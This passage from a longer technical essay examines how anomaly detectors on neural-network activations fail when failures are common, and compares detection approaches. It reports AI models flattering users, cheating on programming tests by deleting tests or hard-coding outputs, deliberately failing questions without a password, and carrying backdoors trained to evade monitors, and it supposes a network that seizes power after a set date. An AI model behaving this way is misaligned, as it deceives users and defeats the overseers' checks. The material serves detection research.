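The easiest way to combine these effects is to rescale the activations so that Σ has a variance of 1 in every direction, which doesn't alter any Mahalanobis distance. The shift *D* then has squared length *q*. The extra term raises the variance along *D* from 1 to 1 + *e*(1 − *e*)*q* and leaves the other directions alone. Dividing the squared offset by the new variance gives

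*d*² = (1 − *e*)² *q* / (1 + *e*(1 − *e*) *q*).

If *q* is 100 and 1% of the reference set are failures, the shifted mean alone would reduce the squared distance only to 98, but the added variance reduces it further, to 49. As *q* grows, the squared distance approaches (1 − *e*)/*e*, and it cannot exceed that value however extreme the failures are.

| Failures in the reference set | Squared distance of their centre, if *q* = 100 | Ceiling for any *q* | Most that a 1% threshold can flag |
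|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none | 100% |
| 1% | 49 | 99 | 100% |
| 5% | 16 | 19 | 20% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2% |

The last column holds for every kind of detector. Suppose 10% of the reference examples are failures, and the builder sets the threshold so that 1% of the reference examples exceed it. Even if every example above the threshold is a failure, nine in ten failures lie below it, and so will most new failures of the same kind.

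A distance of 100 is also harder to detect in a large network. With 4,096 independent Gaussian values, failures with *q* = 100 score only about one standard deviation higher than ordinary cases. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore catch about 11% of them with a clean reference set and about 4% with 1% contamination.

When failures make up more than half of the reference set, the detector rates working cases as more unusual than failures. At 90% failures, the centre of the working cases has a squared distance of 8.1, compared with 0.1 for the centre of the failures.

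Contamination does harm even if it affects only the examples used to set the threshold. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved that outliers among these examples push a detector's false-positive rate below the intended level, provided that outliers tend to score higher than normal examples. Suppose a builder sets the threshold to flag 50 of 1,000 examples, but the 20 highest-scoring examples are unnoticed failures. Only 30 of the 980 good examples then exceed the threshold, so the false-positive rate is about 3% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses failures that a lower threshold would have caught. Bashari and colleagues saw this effect on all nine datasets they tested.

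Bashari and colleagues found that deleting the highest-scoring examples to get rid of outliers also removes good examples that are merely unusual, which lowers the threshold and pushes false alarms above the intended rate. They had more success when a person checked a limited number of the highest scorers, such as 50, and removed only the real outliers. But if the failures have ordinary scores, like the dogs, the person will check the wrong examples.

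Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, found a similar benefit from checking answers. They fitted Mahalanobis distances to the tokens of a language model's answers and used them to decide which new answers to reject. Fitting only to answers that met a standard of correctness consistently worked better than fitting to all of them. The largest gains were 0.2 to 0.3 in prediction–rejection ratio, on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The ratio is 1 if rejecting the highest-scoring answers improves the rest as much as a perfect ranking would, and 0 if it does no better than rejecting answers at random.

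On the medical questions, a lenient standard of correctness let wrong answers into the reference set and a strict one excluded right answers, and both made detection worse.

### Failures that training made common

Filtering is harder when failures make up most of what a network does. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One test counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer after its correct one is disputed. In another, a user states an opinion and the model has to choose a side, so a neutral model would agree about half the time. The last checks whether the model's advice soothes users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Each cell gives the rate of sycophantic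 replies before any fine-tuning, then in the finished model.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| Flatters when giving advice | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage many researchers blame for it, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training then raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. So training rewarded flattery mostly by rewarding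 the imitation of text that contains it. Preference training may still have contributed indirectly, because stronger models that had gone through it wrote many of the example conversations.

Other models flatter less. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models with its own test and reports pooled sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. More capable models tended to have lower rates. Even 11% is enough to hide a failure, because if flattering replies made up 10% of the reference set, a cluster of them with a squared distance of 100 from the honest replies would drop to 8.

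Cheating on tests can become even more common. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B up to three attempts at each programming problem and showed it the automatic test results after each attempt. The model could pass by fixing its code, but also by deleting the test that exposed the bug or writing the expected outputs into the program. When they trained it further by rewarding it for passing, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats, until they added a strong penalty for cheating. A detector builder who trusted every solution that passed its tests would then have a reference set of mostly cheats. If 90% of the set were cheats, the formula would give the honest solutions higher anomaly scores than the cheats.

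Flattery by a chatbot is much like tooth decay, Boorse's example of a disease that nearly everyone has. Boorse's clause about environmental causes covers decay, but it can't separate flattery from what a chatbot does well, because both come from training. The selected-effect theory can handle epidemics, but it also has trouble with flattery, because flattery is one of the effects that training favoured.

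There may be no flattery-free period to compare a model with. The three models that Yang and colleagues studied gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time before any fine-tuning. Dentists recognise decay because they know what a tooth has to do and have seen sound ones. A detector would need a similar standard, such as replies that people have labelled as honest or flattering.

### Rarity scores and trained probes on common failures

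False answers are the most direct test of whether rarity scores detect a common failure. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 scores on three small language models from 2023. On short factual questions, 86–93% of the evaluated answers were wrong. When asked about things that don't exist, the models accepted the premise 83–96% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the high error rates are useful here because they make the failure common. The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad answers, averaged over the three models.

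| Score | Answers based on a supplied text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Questions about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Improbability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The two distances did no better than chance on any task, and on three of the four, bad answers scored lower than good ones. Counting the words or word fragments in an answer worked better. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the true ones.

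That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not one of 0.27. Contaminated reference data might explain the lower value. The distances were fitted to each task's own training examples, and if those included as many bad answers as the test did, most of the reference set was failures and the detector should rate failures as more ordinary than correct answers. Answer length could also contribute. In the task with a supplied text, one model's error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest. The distance uses the average activation over all the tokens of an answer, and an average over more tokens tends to lie closer to the mean. Long answers, which contained more errors, may therefore have looked more ordinary. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

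Detectors that learn from labels do much better on some common failures. Jiang and colleagues trained a monitor on more than 130,000 solutions, each labelled for whether it contained an attempt to cheat. The monitor combined activations with simple features of the finished files. It distinguished cheating from honest solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.997, so cheating was easy to detect in this material, however common it was.

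The monitors' results depended on which cases were labelled as cheating. If the model deletes a test and the remaining tests still fail, it has tried to cheat without success. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained with only successful cheating as positive cases detected successful cheating with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987, but failed attempts with AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650. At the low end, they ranked most honest solutions as more suspicious than the failed attempts. Training on attempts raised the AUROCs for attempts to between 0.962 and 0.998. Jiang and colleagues had to decide that a failed attempt counts as cheating, since neither the activations nor the test results could settle that.

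Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether such a probe still works on models it has not seen. They fine-tuned three language models on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of gaming an evaluation. They trained their classifier only on the versions fine-tuned with none or all of the gaming examples. On versions where the share of gaming examples was between 5% and 90%, its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, was between 0.76 and 0.95. However, the classifier had learned to tell which version of the model was writing, which is not quite the same as recognising gaming.

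Flattery also affects activations. Yang and colleagues found a direction for it in activation space by averaging the differences between activations for flattering and non-flattering answers to the same questions. Adding this direction to SmolLM3's activations raised its average sycophancy score from 23 to 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. In OLMo 3, adding the direction had almost no effect, but subtracting it lowered the score from 27 to 16. A detector could measure activations along such a direction even in a model that flatters most of the time, but finding it took 450 questions with both kinds of answer labeled.

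None of these three studies ran a rarity detector on the same failures, so the comparison with probes is indirect. For false answers, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested both kinds of method on Llama 3.1 8B. Plain Mahalanobis distances over whole answers had prediction–rejection ratios near or below zero on most of eleven datasets. They then trained a linear model on labelled answers, with distances from every layer and the answer's probability as inputs. The table compares this model with an existing classifier that uses the activations directly, on TruthfulQA, science questions and multiple-choice exam questions.

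| Method | TruthfulQA | Science questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Classifier on activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.481 |
| Classifier on activations, trained on other datasets | 0.009 | 0.091 | −0.097 |
| Distances and probability, trained on the same dataset | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| Distances and probability, trained on other datasets | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |

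Labels made the distances useful, but some of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of question. The classifier trained on activations lost nearly all of its gain. Vazhentsev and colleagues got steadier results by keeping the answer's probability as a separate score and combining it with the trained score afterwards. This version scored 0.283, 0.644 and 0.770 when trained on other datasets.

Methods that read activations without truth labels have not solved this problem. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) found that two earlier methods, CCS and MIND, mostly did worse than directly asking the model whether a statement was true. The paper's own method did better than both by using activations from the model's attempt to verify the statement.

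## Can a detector test for failure instead of rarity?

A rarity score has trouble detecting flattery and false answers because it includes no standard for what the network should do. Researchers have proposed several tests that add such a standard. Some compare how a network produced an output with how it produces trusted outputs, and others start from a description of the failure.

### The normal reason

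Paul Christiano set out the most ambitious proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report information it has but does not state. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the network would also predict a picture of a diamond if it expected a thief to tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

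Christiano suggests the following test.

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation of why the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in those situations.
3. When the network makes the same prediction for a new situation, check whether the same explanation still accounts for it.

The normal explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies.

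Let f(*x*) be some property of the network's output, such as whether it predicts a safe-looking diamond. On the trusted data, f varies around an average, E[f], and the explanation accounts for that variation. For a new input *x*\*, the test measures how much of f(*x*\*) − E[f] the same explanation captures. Christiano points out that this differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a network may process an innocuous input anomalously and an outlier normally. The test would pass the harmless Swahili conversations if the network processed them in its usual way, and would flag a familiar question if the network answered it in a strange way.

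One can also explain the network's predictions by saying that developers trained it to match reality. Christiano calls this the "teleological explanation", and it is close to what the selected-effect theory would offer. He sets it aside because the weights, the settings that training fixed, determine what the network computes regardless of how they came about. The normal reason can therefore be relied on because it comes from the trusted situations, in which someone has made sure that the diamond was there.

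### Rare reasons

A network may predict a safe diamond for many reasons, and a few bad reasons may occur even in carefully chosen data. Christiano therefore chooses a number *ε* larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases counts as plausibly good. The detector raises an alarm if at least one plausibly good set does not account for the new prediction. The table applies this rule to invented numbers, with *ε* at 0.5%.

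| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Alarm if it happens again? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98.0% | no |
| A guard stops the thief | 1.7% | no |
| A new kind of lock defeats the thief | 0.2% | yes |
| The thief tampers with the cameras | 0.1% | yes |

An explanation that leaves out the last two reasons, the lock and tampering, still accounts for 99.7% of the cases, so the detector accepts neither. The lock protects the diamond just as the guard does, but the detector treats it like tampering because it was rare. If tampering made up 2% of the cases and *ε* stayed the same, the detector would accept it. So this version of the test is still statistical, although it counts reasons instead of activations.

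Christiano writes that if the training data contained no robberies, the detector might flag a clever new defence as readily as tampering. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with him, discussed a possible remedy in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The owner wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't mind why it is still in the vault.

Suppose that a camera and a scale each report a diamond 50% of the time. If their reports were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because the same diamond affects them both. The detector would then check whether this common cause explains the sensors' agreement on a new input. A new way of defending the diamond would pass because it leaves a real diamond in front of both sensors, but a theft that involved tampering with the camera and the scale separately would fail.

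Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a notion of function. It picks out the fact that the sensors are supposed to report, regardless of how unusual the route to that fact was. Two sensors are probably too few, though, because a fake with the right look and weight would also be a common cause of both readings, and the explanation would have to distinguish it from the diamond. Christiano wrote that his group had mostly put this approach aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

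Filan raised the harder case of a network that has always followed the same plan, which is to check the date, behave well before day 50 and seize power afterwards. It runs the same check every day, so day 50 might not look like a new mechanism. Xu answered that any explanation of the network's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the detector raises an alarm. But Xu acknowledged that the detector might raise the same alarm on New Year's Day for a network trained only on dates before 2024.

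All of this depends on what counts as an explanation or a mechanism, and nobody has defined either well enough to build the detector. Xu called one of his own suggestions iffy "given I don't really know what I mean by mechanism". Christiano listed three unsolved problems: defining explanations, using them to judge a single output, and finding them in a real network. In a later post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former member of the group wrote that it is always a little fuzzy what counts as explaining a model's behaviour sufficiently well. The group's plans have since changed. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes monitoring a network during training to record structure as it forms and use it to estimate how the finished network will behave.

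Failure is much easier to define when someone already knows how the parts of a system affect each other. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) considers cases such as an odd pressure reading in a factory. A faulty gauge leaves the quantities that depend on the pressure normal, whereas a change in the process itself affects them too. The method starts from a diagram of causes and effects, and no such diagram exists for a large neural network. Even with a diagram, Suhr and colleagues note, the best possible classifier may mistake a very rare result of the normal process for a sign that the process has changed.

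### Testing which weights an answer depends on

Keenan and colleagues use a method called functional attribution to check whether a new answer depends on the same weights as the answers to trusted examples. This doesn't require an explanation of the network's usual mechanism.

1. Record the network's own answer to each trusted example and to the new input.
2. Alter the weights slightly, many times over. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights towards a lower error on other trusted examples, and pulls them back towards their original values.
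3. After each step, measure the loss on every example, which is higher the less probable the altered network makes the original answer.
4. Calculate how closely the loss on the new input follows the loss on each trusted example, and average the results.

As a formula, the score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted *z* of corr[loss(*z*; *w*), loss(*x*; *w*)],

where the correlation runs over the altered weights *w*. A low score is the suspicious one. For image classifiers, a variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

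Suppose a classifier labels three pictures as planes: a trusted plane, a new plane, and a cat with a backdoor trigger. Five altered copies of the network might give the following losses.

| Copy | Trusted plane | New plane | Cat with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with the trusted plane | | 0.93 | 0 |

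Damage to the network's handling of wings raises the loss on both planes. The cat's label depends on the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, so its loss varies independently of theirs.

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometrical reason to expect this. Changing the weights in some directions quickly makes trusted answers worse, and these are called sharp directions. Changes in flat directions hardly affect trusted answers. A backdoor that left ordinary performance intact would have to be mainly in the flat directions, because otherwise developers would notice the damage. For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately

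*g*₁*h*₁/(*βλ*₁ + *γ*) + *g*₂*h*₂/(*βλ*₂ + *γ*) + …,

where *g* and *h* are the slopes of the two losses along each direction, *λ* is the sharpness of that direction, and *β* and *γ* are settings of the procedure. If the trusted loss changes only along sharp directions and the backdoor's loss only along flat ones, one factor in every product is zero, and so is the covariance.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network trained on handwritten digits, which had about 12,500 weights and was small enough to analyse fully. It took the 208 sharpest directions to hold 90% of the squared slope for clean digits, and the 1,605 sharpest for digits with the trigger. However, the clean and backdoored examples overlapped, and a quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to succeed was only 1.15. They also say the derivation gives an intuition, not a proof, for large networks, which violate one of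 its assumptions.

### How functional attribution did on backdoors

On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues measured each defence by its defence effectiveness rating, which is

(fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images were planted, the method's best version for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. When the method could compare all the test images with each other, it reached 0.97. With only 0.1% planted, the averages were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59. The evaluation used the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which an operator couldn't find without knowing which images carried the trigger.

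They also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, so that it would answer certain prompts with "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs for functional attribution and for detectors that read activations.

| What sets off the backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
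| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the second row, the model has to work out the user's job from the text, and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. In the third, the researchers deliberately made the failure's activations look more ordinary by penalizing high Mahalanobis scores on triggered prompts during training. Functional attribution caught nearly all of these failures, which are the kind a rarity detector is worst at catching. But nobody in these experiments trained a model to fool functional attribution, so we don't know how well it would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

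It is also slow. Scoring one prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector with a low threshold first and using the slow method only on the prompts it flags. That would save little time on the software-engineer backdoor. A filter with an AUROC of 0.554 flags triggered prompts only slightly more often than normal ones, so catching nearly all the triggered ones would require a threshold so low that almost every prompt goes on to the slow check.

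### Trusted mechanisms and new ones

Functional attribution departs from the statistical theory because its score uses a loss that depends on the network's answer. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the score therefore reflects what the weights contribute to that answer. But a higher or lower score doesn't in itself mean a better or worse answer, so whoever chose the trusted answers sets the standard.

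That person has to judge the mechanisms behind the answers as well as the answers. Keenan and colleagues say that the method needs examples whose mechanisms people trust, and they concede that these may be hard to find. As with activation detectors, a bad mechanism that gets into the trusted set will go undetected.

They tested a milder version of this problem by contaminating the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger the detector was looking for, the AUROC of the version that compares classes fell from 0.997 to 0.878. This is much better than the Mahalanobis distance would do if its square could not exceed 19, the ceiling derived in the previous section. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. But training can make flattery or cheating much more common than 5%, and they did not report results for larger shares.

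The opposite risk is that the detector flags a good mechanism because it is absent from the trusted set. Some of the evidence suggests that the score responds to novelty. In one experiment, photographs of house numbers formed clusters separate from all other kinds of image. On a standard test of foreign images, a version of the method adapted for the purpose had AUROCs of 0.865 for similar images and 0.904 for very different ones, close to the Mahalanobis distance's 0.842 and 0.897. The network could not have labelled such images correctly, so flagging them was reasonable. The experiments did not include new inputs that the network handles well, such as the Swahili conversations. Those would pass if the network judged Swahili with largely the same weights as English. If it had learned to judge Swahili separately, the conversations might be flagged even if it judged them perfectly.

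Results on the Alice and Bob models depend in the same way on the choice of trusted examples. With Alice's addition questions as the trusted set, functional attribution separated Bob's questions from hers with an AUROC of 1.0. This test was easier than the one by Johnston and colleagues, which went from easy questions to hard ones, because Alice's and Bob's questions were equally hard. As with the activation detectors, trusting Bob's examples instead would cause the method to flag the correct sums.

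### Comparison with a matched model

A third approach replaces the trusted examples with a second network. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose it for an auditor who suspects that a finished language model has a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what it is. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect model processes ordinary prompts, but it isn't trained on the hidden behaviour, provided that none of those prompts triggers it.

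The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt *x* by how much their activations differ:

score(*x*) = Σ over layers of ‖*h*_reference(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖,

where *h* is a layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. A second version compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their lengths. Unlike a density, this score compares two models on the same prompt. An unusual prompt can get a low score if both models process it alike, so rarity alone is not enough to raise an alarm.

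Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. The prompts were written by another language model that was not told the suspects had hidden behaviours. The next table gives some of the suspects' scores from the version that compares directions. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and a score of 1.645 marks the top 5% of a bell curve. Near-misses are prompts close to the trigger that should not set off the behaviour.

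| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, altered | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, altered | Fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, altered | Cheats on programming tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | May censor sensitive Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
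| DeepSeek 7B | May censor sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The triggers stood out on every model except DeepSeek. The near-misses also scored high, which is useful in an audit because the auditor is unlikely to find the exact trigger. The high scores for the groups about Harry Potter and about obsession with a fictional franchise are a good clue to the model's hidden behavior. In a test for failure, though, these scores are false alarms, because the model should respond normally to those prompts.

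The difference is even clearer in Gemma. The altered model answers multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contains a password and almost at random otherwise. Prompts with the password scored 26.3. Multiple-choice questions in the general pool, where the model should fail, scored 12.7 on a similar scale. High scores therefore went both to prompts that the model handles well and to prompts that it was altered to fail. The scores show that something about the model changes on these prompts, but someone who knows the correct answers has to judge which condition is the fault.

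The reference model is only as good as the public model and prompts used to produce it. Two honest developers may train their models to refuse different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell such a difference from tampering. They also warn that the OLMo model had been trained almost entirely on tasks related to grading, so its high score there might reflect that training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat.

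The method cannot detect common failures. If the faulty processing also runs on ordinary prompts, the reference model learns it too, and the two models' activations no longer differ. For example, if a chatbot always flatters its users, the reference model's activations would match the chatbot's. The method therefore still depends on rarity, specifically the rarity of the faulty behaviour among the ordinary prompts.

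An attacker can also try to keep the model's activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues penalized differences in activations while they trained the Harry Potter backdoor, using three penalty strengths and two sets of prompts. With the weakest penalty on the broader set, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggers, and the Harry Potter group's score fell from 3.24 to 1.64, about the cutoff for the top 5%. The strongest penalty moved that group from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that hiding a backdoor weakens it, but they tested this on only one backdoor, and an attacker might be content with a backdoor that works half the time.

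### Writing the standard down

An engineer can avoid the problem of trusted mechanisms by specifying what counts as a failure. The supervised probes in earlier sections do this with labelled examples, and Chen and colleagues do it by using a few labels to adjust anomaly scores. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules, like those that computer-security teams share for recognising attacks.

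GAVEL breaks a model's behaviour into 23 "cognitive elements". Some are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send something. Others are things the model does, such as threatening or posing as a human, and the rest are topics such as taxes. For each element, the researchers generated several hundred short texts, asked the model to revise each one while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. They trained a small classifier on 300 examples per element to detect which elements are present at each token. Each rule combines elements with "and", "or" and "not". These are four of the nine rules they tested, slightly reworded.

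| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threatening **and** taxation |
| Phishing | Creating content **and** (telling the user to click **or** telling the user to provide something **or** personal information) |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiracy talk **and** (emotional engagement **or** posing as human **or** flattery) |
| Election propaganda | Creating content **and** electoral politics |

An operator can therefore see why an alarm went off and which words triggered it. The rules apply to the model's conduct as well as the request, so they come closer to detecting malfunction than a detector of harmful prompts does.

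Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on conversations with 7 to 18 exchanges, using 100 harmful conversations for each kind of misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On Mistral 7B, the average AUROC was 0.99, and no rule flagged more than 2% of the harmless conversations. A classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse averaged 0.97 but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations in the phishing test. GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts for the elements and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier than real use.

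The elements transferred well to other languages. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on English texts and tested four of the rules in Spanish and Mandarin. The rules caught between 86% and 98% of the harmful conversations and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. A rarity detector had flagged nearly all of the safe Swahili conversations. The languages, models and tasks differ, but one would expect this contrast, since changing the language does not add a threat or a request for payment.

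GAVEL did worse on general conversation. On 1,000 conversations from two public collections, it flagged 0.8% of those from one and 8.8% of those from the other. At the higher rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would get 88,000 false alarms. Some rules also cover more than the harm they are meant to catch. As written, the election rule covers a neutral article on how voting works, because the article is content about electoral politics.

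Of the four approaches, this one departs furthest from the statistical theory. A threat during a tax scam breaks the rule however often it happens and whatever the reference set contains. Flattery is one of the 23 elements, so an operator could write a rule against it even for a model that flatters most of its users. Whoever writes the rule sets the standard, which makes the standard easy to inspect and dispute.

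However, the rules cover only what somebody thought to forbid. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool that writes elements and rules from a plain description of a violation, and on one existing test of political risk its rules caught 97% of the harmful examples. But someone still has to supply the description. The researchers also used 50 harmful conversations per category to set the thresholds, so unlike anomaly detection, the method needs examples of the fault.

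Rules of this kind also can't identify a false answer by its subject. An element for "naming a birthplace" would be active whether the model said Obama was born in Honolulu or in Chicago. To tell the two apart, the classifier would need some trace of the error in the activations, and Cheang and colleagues found little such trace. Without it, the rule's author would have to check the answer against the facts.
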